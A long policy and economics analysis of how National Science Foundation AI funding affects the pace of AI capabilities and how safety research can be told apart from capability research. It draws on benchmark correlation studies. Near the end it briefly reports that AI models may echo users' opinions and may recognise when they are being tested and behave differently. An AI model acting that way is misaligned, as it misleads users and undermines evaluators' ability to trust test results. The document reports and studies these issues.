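Here g is annual growth in output per person (1.8 percent), s is the share of output spent on research and on putting new technology to use (6.5 percent), and r is the interest rate (5 percent). The formula gives a benefit of about $5.50 for each dollar spent. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that all growth comes from this spending. Clancy estimates that an extra dollar of government research brings $2 to $5 in benefits, based on studies of particular programmes.

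One of those studies looked at projects that NIH funded with an unexpected budget increase after the 2008 financial crisis. These projects did between 7 and 43 percent worse than NIH's normal ones, depending on the measure. The gap is fairly small at the lower end, perhaps because reviewers are not very good at predicting which projects will succeed. For the same reason, a funder that cuts its lowest-ranked grants will lose some of its best ones.

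### What carries over to AI

Nearly all of these estimates come from times and fields in which the government paid for a large share of research. It pays for a much smaller share of AI research, as a comparison of public and private spending shows. The national figures are from Clancy and the medical figure is from Azoulay and colleagues. The AI figures compare federal plans and requests for FY2025 with the five leading AI companies' estimated research spending in 2025.

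| Research | Public dollars per private dollar |
|---|---|
| All US research, 1964 | over 2.00 |
| All US research, 1990 | about 0.75 |
| US medical research, 2008 (NIH and companies only) | 0.47 |
| All US research, 2022 | 0.24 |
| AI, main federal agencies, 2025 | about 0.03 |
| AI, NSF alone, 2025 | about 0.02 |

Such a large difference makes it risky to apply a percentage from one field to another. Suppose federal agencies increased their $1.64 billion of spending on core AI research by 10 percent, or $164 million. If AI companies responded as the industries studied by Moretti and colleagues did, they would raise their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent. That is $2.5 billion to $3.7 billion, or at least $15 for each added public dollar. If they instead added the 20 cents per dollar that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, the increase would be at most $33 million.

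The two answers differ by a factor of about a hundred, and the lower one is far more believable. AI companies already spend as much as investors and chip suppliers allow, and a slightly larger federal budget would hardly change their plans. Even 20 cents may be too high for grants on subjects the companies already study. Full crowding out is also unlikely, because a company with a $19 billion research budget will not cancel a project when a university wins a $600,000 grant for similar work.

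The outcomes that economists measure also fit AI badly. Patents are a useful measure in medicine, where companies need them to protect their products, but they miss much of what universities contribute to AI. Productivity is a broader measure, but it tracks what the economy produces rather than what AI systems can do. A new training method could make AI systems far more capable years before it affects national output, while a modest tool adopted by millions of offices could raise output without making AI systems much more capable.

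Timing also makes the effect hard to measure. The productivity gains took 8 to 15 years to appear, and Clancy considers 20 years a reasonable estimate for basic science. AI companies can adopt a published method within months, so the delay may be much shorter when a grant produces something they can use immediately. Most of the historical estimates also describe research done largely by hand. Clancy expects maturing AI to raise the return on research, but by an unknown amount, because experiments and data may still slow progress.

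Some of the findings should apply to AI better than the numbers do. Public money tends to add most when the recipient has no other source of funding, which in AI describes a university group working on a neglected question better than a startup that investors already want to fund. Cutting grants probably moves some academics towards company money and makes their results less open. Researchers in other fields and countries use much of what a grant produces, so neither funders nor governments can limit the effects to the field or country they intended.

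#### How to study NSF's computing grants

None of the studies described here isolates the effect of NSF's computing grants. Fieldhouse and Mertens combine NSF with much larger agencies, and Babina and colleagues combine many federal programmes. The method Azoulay and colleagues used to study NIH would be hard to apply to NSF, because NSF programme officers can pass over a highly rated proposal to fund a lower-rated one. Without a fixed cutoff, comparing funded and rejected proposals would partly measure the officers' judgement.

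Sudden changes in funding offer a better opportunity to measure the effect. If a staff shortage delayed some computing awards for a year while similar ones went out on time, economists could compare the two groups, provided that officials had not chosen which awards to delay for political reasons. The grants that NSF cancelled in 2025 are a poor test for AI because the administration chose them by subject and mostly left AI methods alone.

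Such a study would need measures suited to the field, such as how often developers use a group's code or datasets, where the group's students go to work, and whether other teams publish the same idea soon afterwards. The last would be especially useful because it would show how long the field had to wait for an idea when the original group lost its funding. But companies now keep many of their methods secret, so an idea could seem lost when a company had already found it.

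## Estimating the effect on the pace of AI capabilities

No study isolates the effect of NSF's computing grants, so it has to be estimated from how much the grants contribute to the inputs that make AI systems more capable. The four main inputs are compute, algorithmic progress (better methods that give the same capability with less compute), researchers, and AI systems that now do research themselves. NSF contributes mainly to algorithmic progress and the supply of researchers. It pays for little of the compute and none of the companies' internal AI systems.

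### What makes AI systems more capable

Forecasters often combine compute and methods into one quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

If a developer doubles its training compute and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute grows fourfold. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. The pace of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an early estimate, found that better algorithms contributed roughly half as much as compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who led that earlier work, raised his best guess to a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models to estimate a gain of about threefold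 a year.

The table shows what different estimates imply if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. It gives shares of growth on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling counts the same.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 34% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3-fold | 44% |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 62% |

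Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tested methods directly, instead of inferring progress from published models, by training small language models, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

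The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain from switching to an early form of the transformer was a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind published in 2022 under the name Chinchilla, added a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total efficiency gain, and the transformer alone for 72 percent.

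This is a long extrapolation because the LSTM experiments, as Ho pointed out, used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, about five orders of magnitude below the runs they are meant to explain. He also thinks that better training data may account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data, although they cite a claim that one recent dataset made training ten times as efficient. Most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by less than a factor of three.

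The formula for effective compute is misleading if large gains appear only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when developers have enough training compute to exploit them. A university could then publish an excellent method that had no effect on the frontier until companies bought more chips. Cutting the grant that funded the method would not delay progress if someone else found it while chips were still the constraint.

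#### AI systems that do research

AI's own contribution to AI research is the newest input and the hardest to measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people working on OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged very demanding code on about 2 percent of working days in spring 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. In a July research note, METR (2026), a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much more research the company's staff were doing. It obtained a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 under one set of assumptions, but warned that AI-written code may be wordier and that some of it is barely useful.

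METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The gap between that figure and the doubled pace suggests that the self-reports are inflated, that something other than employees' output limits research, or both. One reason for inflation, which METR noted in a survey published in May, is that people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

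Universities can use the AI models that companies sell, but not the unreleased ones that do much of the research, and they cannot afford to run models on the same scale as the companies. As AI systems take over more of the research, NSF's share of the total effort shrinks even faster than its share of the spending.

### How much of the progress comes from universities

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable AI models for 2025, only one of which universities produced on their own. But model counts do not show who invented the methods. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the innovations in the ten largest language models with public documentation and found that most of these innovations came from Google, OpenAI and Meta.

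A more detailed list comes from Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. He went through the technical reports for Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found 36 innovations used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. His table classes seven of them, or 19 percent, as academic. Four of the seven came from the United States:

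- FlashAttention (2022), which calculates attention faster by making better use of a chip's memory.
- Context parallelism (2023), which spreads a long text over many chips.
- Annealing on high-quality data (2024), which ends training with the best material.
- Warp specialization (2014), which divides work among groups of threads inside a graphics chip.

Academia accounted for four of the 15 innovations from before 2022 and three of the 21 later ones. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they fit the growing dominance of companies. The list has other weaknesses. Developers tend to cite their own colleagues, and five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Barnett assigns each paper to a single sector, so a joint paper by a company and a university counts for only one of them. He also had to leave out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and everything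 developers do after pretraining.

AI innovations have not always required expensive hardware. The eight inventors of the transformer trained their models on one machine with eight graphics chips, and about half of the 36 innovations needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide. But the computing power used for a typical innovation has roughly doubled every year. If that continues, a typical project in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. NSF's entire $100 million programme of regional computing hubs could support roughly four to eight such projects for a year.

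Counting innovations also gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' results allow a rough correction. The two changes responsible for 88 percent of the gain came from Google and DeepMind. If universities produced 19 percent of the remainder, their share of Barnett's list, they contributed about 2 percent of the total gain, and American universities about 1 percent.

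That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the university research behind the transformer and the training of its inventors. The correction also counts FlashAttention as contributing nothing, because Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, and FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing their number. A reasonable estimate is that universities directly supply between 2% and 20% of the methods in leading language models, depending on whether innovations are weighted by their effect or just counted. NSF funded only part of that work.

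### If public money adds to private effort

The simplest model treats public and private money as parts of one pool. Suppose that public spending equals a share s of private spending, and that each public dollar does as much for AI capability as m private dollars. Public money then increases the effective pool by a factor of 1 + m·s. Private inputs would have grown by that factor anyway if everyone had waited a little longer, so the time gained is

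time gained (years) = ln(1 + m·s) / g

where g is the yearly growth of inputs on a logarithmic scale. For illustration, let s be 1 percent and let inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, which makes g equal to 0.916. If a public dollar is worth one private dollar, abolishing the subsidy would set AI capabilities back by 4 days. If it is worth five, the setback is 19 days, and if it is worth twenty, 73 days.

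The research budgets of the five leading AI companies in 2025 give better values for s. The table uses the low end of the range for NSF's AI methods research and the high end for its whole AI total. Growth is still 2.5-fold a year, and m is still an illustrative assumption.

| Public money counted | s | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1.0% | 4 days | 19 days | 73 days |
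| NSF's AI methods research (low estimate) | 0.6% | 2 days | 12 days | 45 days |
| NSF's whole AI total (high estimate) | 2.0% | 8 days | 38 days | 134 days |
| Core AI research at the main federal agencies | 3.0% | 12 days | 56 days | 187 days |

These are the effects of removing all the funding. Cutting it from the $965 million NSF planned for FY2025 to the $655 million requested for FY2027 would have a much smaller effect. Under the high estimate of 2 percent, the cut would delay AI capabilities by about 3, 12 or 38 days for the three values of m.

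The figures in the table depend on how fast spending on compute grows. Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Using those rates would lower every figure by between a sixth and a third, because faster growth makes up a shortfall sooner. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the figures would more than double.

Most of the uncertainty is in m, which nobody has measured for AI. Dyèvre found that spillovers from public research are two to three times as large as those from private research. If the same held for AI, and s is between 1 and 2 percent, all of NSF's AI funding would be worth about one to three weeks. But m may be lower, because much of that funding pays for applying existing AI to biology or the geosciences. An m of 20 would require academics to produce, on average, twenty times as much useful progress per dollar as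 the companies that build the models. This is conceivable, because academics publish what they find and companies often repeat each other's secret work, but it is hard to reconcile with the small academic share of recent innovations.

### If public ideas multiply private effort

Adding the two kinds of money together may miss what makes public research valuable. A company can run a thousand experiments on a new idea from a university, so the idea makes all of its later spending more productive. To allow for this, one can multiply the inputs:

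effective input = (public money)^b × (private money)^a

The exponents describe how strongly the result responds to each. With b at 0.1, for example, 10 percent more public money raises the effective input by about 1 percent. A lasting cut lowers the input once, and growing private spending then makes up the loss at a rate of a·g a year:

delay (years) = b × |ln(new / old)| / (a × g)

With the same growth rate as before, the cut from $965 million to $655 million causes a delay of about 17 days if b is 0.1 and a is 0.9, or 66 days if b is 0.3 and a is 0.7. These exponents are also illustrative. The delay is the same for every later milestone.

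The ratio of public to private spending does not appear in this formula, which makes the result look independent of how small NSF is. It enters through the exponents. At current spending levels, the value of a public dollar relative to a private one is

m = (b / a) / s

With s at 2 percent, an exponent of 0.1 implies that a public dollar is worth nearly 6 private dollars, and an exponent of 0.3 implies 21. The difference between the two models' estimates therefore comes more from assumptions about how productive a public dollar is than from assumptions about how research works. If public and private dollars are worth the same, the multiplicative model gives a delay of 3 days, much like the additive one. If a public dollar is worth two to three private ones, it gives 6 to 9 days.

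Two further considerations lower the estimate. The formula treats a cut to NSF as a cut to all public research, though other public funders also support it. If the other federal agencies kept their budgets, a one-third cut to NSF's 30 percent share of core AI funding would reduce the federal total by about a tenth, and the delays would fall from 17 and 66 days to about 5 and 17. Including Canadian, European and Chinese funders would shorten them further. And if AI systems have doubled the pace of research throughout the industry, companies make up a given loss in about half the time.

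The multiplicative model is also suitable only for moderate changes in funding, not very deep cuts. As public funding approaches zero, the delay it predicts becomes infinite, even though companies can plainly make discoveries by themselves.

### Time lags and trained researchers

Neither model includes the time between paying for research and using it. The average NSF grant lasts three years. If the agency cut its new awards by a third and left existing grants alone, total support would be about 11 percent lower in the first year, 21 percent lower in the second and 32 percent lower in the third. In the multiplicative model with b at 0.1, the delay would be 5 days after the first year and 17 days after the third. Researchers then need time to finish and publish their work.

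AI developers adopt some academic methods within months and others only after many years. Among the American academic methods in Barnett's list, annealing on high-quality data was used in Llama 3 about two months after its publication, and context parallelism after nine months. Warp specialization, from a paper published three years before the transformer, was not used in DeepSeek-V3 until nearly eleven years after publication. Grants made today may therefore affect AI systems next year or in the late 2030s, and it is seldom possible to predict which.

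NSF funding takes longer to affect AI capabilities through the people it trains than through most of the papers it supports. The method that gave about 4,400 NSF-funded graduate students in AI for FY2025 gives about 2,200 for the FY2027 request. If a fifth of students finish each year and about 70 percent of graduates join companies, the request would eventually lead to about 440 fewer graduates a year, including 310 fewer who join companies. Some of those students would find other support, so the loss would be smaller.

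A loss of that size is noticeable but not crippling. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, according to a summary of the 2026 AI Index by Business Data Solutions, and the additional graduates went into academia rather than industry. That reverses a long trend, since MIT Sloan reported in 2023 that university research faculties had stayed about the same size after 2006 while industry's hiring rose eightfold. Companies can also raise pay, recruit physicists and mathematicians or hire abroad, although each of these takes researchers away from other work.

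The value of an extra researcher in the 2030s depends on how much research AI systems do by then. If they do most of it, NSF's failure to support some students in 2027 will hardly affect the pace of progress. If AI systems remain assistants that make each good researcher far more productive, losing a researcher will slow progress more than it does today. METR found that AI mainly assisted Anthropic's staff in 2026, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

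### The case for a large effect

Public money may change the pace of AI mainly through rare events, whose effect an average would obscure. Epoch AI's early study found that the transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If algorithms contribute half as much as compute, and therefore a third of the total, that equals about eight months of overall progress. An idea of that importance would have a far larger effect than the days and weeks estimated in the two models.

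Such an idea makes a difference only until someone else finds it. The average lead it gives the field is therefore

expected lead = p × D × v

where p is the chance that NSF's money produces such an idea in a given year, D is how many years sooner it comes than it otherwise would, and v is how much progress it is worth. With v at eight months, here are some illustrative values:

| Chance per year | Years sooner | Expected lead |
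|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 5 days |
| 5% | 2 | 24 days |
| 5% | 10 | 122 days |

In the middle case, the field has at any moment roughly a one in ten chance of being eight months ahead because of NSF, and otherwise gains nothing from this source. The average gain is three or four weeks, but the possible eight-month gain matters more to someone who fears an abrupt jump in capability.

The history of reinforcement learning gives some support to the larger estimates. Its revival might have come a decade later if the Air Force had not paid two researchers to work on it. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that these models were as large an improvement as the transformer on some tests. Gundlach and colleagues also expect progress to depend more on occasional new designs than on steady refinement. A funder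 that supports unfashionable designs is more likely to find such a design than a company improving its current product.

Recent history suggests the opposite, since the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and the first widely used reasoning models all came from companies. A university may also fail to recognise its own great idea, because an improvement that grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the most valuable advances in language models had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's figures suggest that inventing a method can take little compute, so the difficulty for universities may be proving that it matters, and they then depend on a company to try it.

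AI systems could shorten the wait for a neglected idea by letting companies test thousands of possibilities that human employees would not have time to test. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that this has limits, because even millions of automated researchers would have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. An expected lead of four months therefore requires a field that companies ignore and a discovery that a small laboratory can recognise, both of which have become less common, while a lead of a few weeks requires much less.

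### The world frontier, the American lead and the spread of methods

All of these estimates concern the world frontier, meaning the most capable systems anywhere. People who defend NSF's budget often care more about whether American developers stay ahead of Chinese ones. A cut might slow the frontier but hardly change that lead, because Chinese companies also use what American academics publish, as DeepSeek did with warp specialization.

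In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, according to AI Index figures reported by Quartz. NSF funding probably adds more to that lead by training students than by producing ideas, because people move between countries less readily than papers do. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, which makes the country more dependent on the people it trains, but the benefit of training them takes years to arrive.

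Public research has a clearer effect on how quickly other developers can match what the leaders have already done. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the least compute any model had needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is several times faster than most estimates of progress at the frontier, partly because later developers can train on the output of a stronger model and already know that the goal is achievable.

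Academics are well placed to help with this kind of progress because they publish their code and have good reason to look for methods that work on cheap hardware. Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. NSF is now paying the institute to build open models for science. A grant of this kind may help many smaller groups reach a dangerous capability sooner, even if it doesn't change when the first company reaches it.

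### Capabilities sped up while NSF was being cut

The events of 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test. NSF cancelled grants, lost a third of its staff and made far fewer new awards, while AI capabilities advanced faster. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, according to the METR assessment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

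This is good evidence against the claim that progress at the frontier depends from month to month on new NSF grants. If it did, the disruption should have slowed the leading companies, or at least kept them from doubling their pace. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, although it was not confident of this.

The test is far too imprecise to distinguish between the estimates above. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8, equivalent to Anthropic making 18 to 34 months of progress in a year. A delay of 17 days, or even 66, would be too small to detect within that range. METR's overall judgement allows an even wider range, as it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

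Other changes also overwhelmed any effect of the cuts. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* connects the change to reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, before the cuts. Those models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones on three of the paper's four measures, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced in the same period with a fully staffed NSF.

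The assessment also has limits. It covers one company, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative and that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

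The cuts also mostly missed AI research, so they could not have slowed it much, whatever the value of the grants.

The test's main limitation is that it covers too short a period. Researchers on three-year grants awarded in 2023 were still working in 2025. Most of the people who joined AI companies that year had begun their doctorates around 2020, and the methods in DeepSeek-V3 date from 2014 to 2024. Most of the first papers lost to the 2025 cuts would have appeared in 2026 or 2027, and the first missing graduates would have finished around 2030. The short-run evidence is therefore almost no help in judging whether NSF shapes AI over ten or twenty years, as its supporters argue.

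If companies automate most AI research before 2030, the students and ideas lost in 2025 will have had little chance to affect the pace of AI capabilities. But if current methods stop improving and the field needs a new design, those losses could matter more than all the effects of days and weeks estimated with the models.

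## Telling safety research from capability research

The share of this funding that goes to safety matters as much as its effect on the pace of AI, but the National Science Foundation does not list a separate amount for safety in its AI budget. Finding that share requires sorting individual grants, and the result depends heavily on what counts as safety research.

### Purpose, measurement and side effects

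The easiest way to tell safety research from capability research is to read what applicants say their work is for. Anyone can do this, because NSF publishes abstracts of its awards. The Federation of American Scientists sorted a sample of 500 abstracts this way in *Trust Issues*. But applicants write proposals to win money, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing* that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to please a funder. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

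A programme's stated aims can also include both safety and capabilities. AI Forge, a joint programme of NSF and DARPA, covers the safety topics of interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge* says such research could also speed up the adoption of AI, and an NSF official said the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

A more demanding test is to check what the researchers plan to measure. Suppose a team wants to make a chatbot more truthful and counts its correct answers to general-knowledge questions. A larger model would get more of them right without the team's help, so the count cannot separate safety progress from general gains in capability. A better measure is how closely the chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy, because that match does not reliably improve with model size. However, many abstracts do not mention a measure, and theoretical work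 may not have one.

The remaining test is whether the results would also make AI systems more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this side effect a "capabilities externality." This test matters most to someone worried about the pace of AI, but it is the hardest to apply because the effect depends on how other people use the results.

### How training from human feedback made products more useful

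Training from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, is the best-known safety method that also greatly improved capabilities. Developers have people choose between answers, use those choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The method appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour even though nobody can write down a formula for it.

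A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Training on human feedback teaches it to answer. People also prefer correct, complete answers, so the training rewards competence as well as good behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed this out five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers were then collecting preferences on tasks such as summarising and writing code, and users prefer smarter models.

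Human feedback had mixed effects on safety. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also reward models for agreeing with users, because people like to hear that they are right. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. They also found that chat models were worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy than base models, which have had no such training. The chat models' calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average. Human feedback may not account for all of that difference, since it is only one part of how developers turn a base model into a chat model.

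Safety research is responsible for only part of the commercial benefit, because companies wanted models that follow instructions and would probably have found some way to train them anyway. The side effect of the safety research is how much sooner this happened, which nobody has measured.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, used the word "safetywashing" for presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. To find out which benchmarks, or standard tests, made this easy, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighting the benchmarks to best capture the differences between the models. This score accounted for 71 percent of the variation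 in the scores.

They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and −100 percent means the reverse order. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. In the table, a positive number means more capable models scored as safer.

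| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
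| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. Benchmarks on which scores fell as capability rose are useful too, because they identify problems that get worse as models improve. For instance, a model with more knowledge of biology also has more information that could help someone make a weapon.

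Small differences in a measure can decide the result. Two common ways to score calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, had correlations of 20.1 and 95.5 percent with the accuracy of chat models. The higher figure belongs to the Brier score, which is the sum of two averages:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as p approaches 1, so a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if its calibration hasn't improved.

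#### Criticism and later work

Ren and colleagues published the study at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised it in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the commenter nostalgebraist complained that one diagram used a benchmark's "slope" without defining it. The definition matters because a correlation between rankings ignores the size of the differences between scores. If all the models score between 40 and 42 out of 100, capability may determine their order, but safety researchers would still have nearly all the improvement left to make.

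The correlation also shows only that capable models do well on a benchmark. A method that improves the benchmark score may not make a model more capable. Ren and colleagues did not claim that a low correlation makes a benchmark good. They left out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their results provide little evidence about interpretability, which is a large part of academic safety work.

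Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such correlations can depend heavily on which models are tested and how safety is scored. They tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of an agent's actions and decide whether the actions were unsafe. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with accuracy on safe records alone. The correlation with accuracy on safe records had been 0.85 for the first nine models. A model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models on R-Judge's main score.

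Ren and colleagues used 26 models, also a small sample. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 40 percent across 26 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70 percent. Their cut-off therefore cannot separate borderline benchmarks, although this uncertainty hardly matters for benchmarks with correlations near 80 or 90 percent.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) has since applied the same kind of audit to academics' claims about AI capabilities, using the study as its closest model. A newer difficulty, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. A good safety score may then reflect the model's ability to spot a test.

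### Weighing safety against capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers report how much each safety method improves a safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs, and how much it changes an indicator of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. A method that improves detection without changing accuracy improves the balance between safety and capability. If both rise together, the gain in detection may be only what a more capable model would have achieved anyway.

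NSF helped fund this idea through the graduate fellowship Hendrycks held at the time. A count of research grants would leave out that contribution to safety.

Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build them. This reply is convincing for most university work, because companies are improving their models quickly regardless of what universities do.

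A harder objection is that side effects are difficult to predict, and funders have to decide before anyone has measured them. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, suggested that work on calibration would have a smaller side effect than work on accuracy. The 2024 study, which they both helped to write, supported this for one of the two calibration measures. They also suggested teaching models lasting human values instead of users' preferences about tasks. But in the study, scores on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral knowledge, correlated with capability even more strongly than scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of users' preferences.

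The two measurements also don't account for adoption. A method that makes a self-driving car reliable enough to sell may attract billions of dollars in investment without improving the car's average performance much. The proposal is therefore better suited to judging finished research than to choosing between grant applications, where reviewers can only roughly estimate the side effect.

### A procedure for sorting grants

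A workable procedure uses all three tests but records a project's side effect on capabilities separately from its label as safety or capability research. Safety research with a large side effect on capabilities is still safety research, and a funder needs to know both facts.

1. Write down which failure of an AI system the project would prevent, detect or explain. Use the abstract and the solicitation, and ignore words such as "trustworthy". If there is no such failure, the grant is not safety research.
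2. Find out how the researchers will measure success, and whether a more capable system would do as well without their method. If it would, class the grant as mixed. If the abstract gives no measure, note this and rely on the purpose.
3. Rate the capability side effect as small, moderate or large, and record how it would happen: through better performance, lower cost or easier adoption.
4. Have a second person repeat the exercise independently. Report the money that both readers class as safety and the money that either does.

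The table applies the first three steps to five NSF awards. The ratings are judgements based on short public descriptions, and reading the full proposals might change some of them.

| Award | AI failure addressed | Measure of success | Side effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | People cannot explain how large models work | None given for safety | Moderate | Safety |
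| Robots in unfamiliar conditions (Safe Learning-Enabled Systems) | Robots fail in situations they did not train for | Success on difficult ground | Large for robots, small for chatbots | Mixed |
| Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning | None as a main aim | Mainly better models | Large | Capability |
| Fabric for AI-Driven Science | None | Faster research | Small | Application |
| Research agenda for securing AI | Attacks on AI systems | None given | Small | Safety |

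Three of these are fairly easy to classify. The machine-learning institute works on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, and on uses such as protein engineering, according to Granted AI's *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*. CHTC's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation’s future data backbone* describes the Fabric for AI-Driven Science as a five-year, $24.5 million project to build data services for researchers. The project could still affect capabilities if developers train general models on the data. The security award, listed in NSF's *EAGER* record, gives the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 to set out what research the field needs.

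#### Where careful readers would disagree

The National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers inspect and alter the internal calculations of the largest open AI models. Ordinary commercial services do not allow this, and few universities could afford the computers to do it themselves. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025 to the project, which Northeastern University leads and which runs until April 2028. The money pays for shared computing, a software library and training for researchers around the country.

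David Bau's project could be classed entirely as safety research because its main purpose is to understand AI systems, but its abstract promises a better understanding of models' capabilities as well as their safety problems. Bau told NSF that he wanted to understand the mechanisms "behind the strength" of language models. The Federation of American Scientists counted shared computing for AI research as capabilities work, so its classification rules could support either answer. The project probably has a moderate side effect on capabilities, because researchers who find the part of a model that does a task can use that knowledge to improve the model, but the service only runs existing models and doesn't train new ones.

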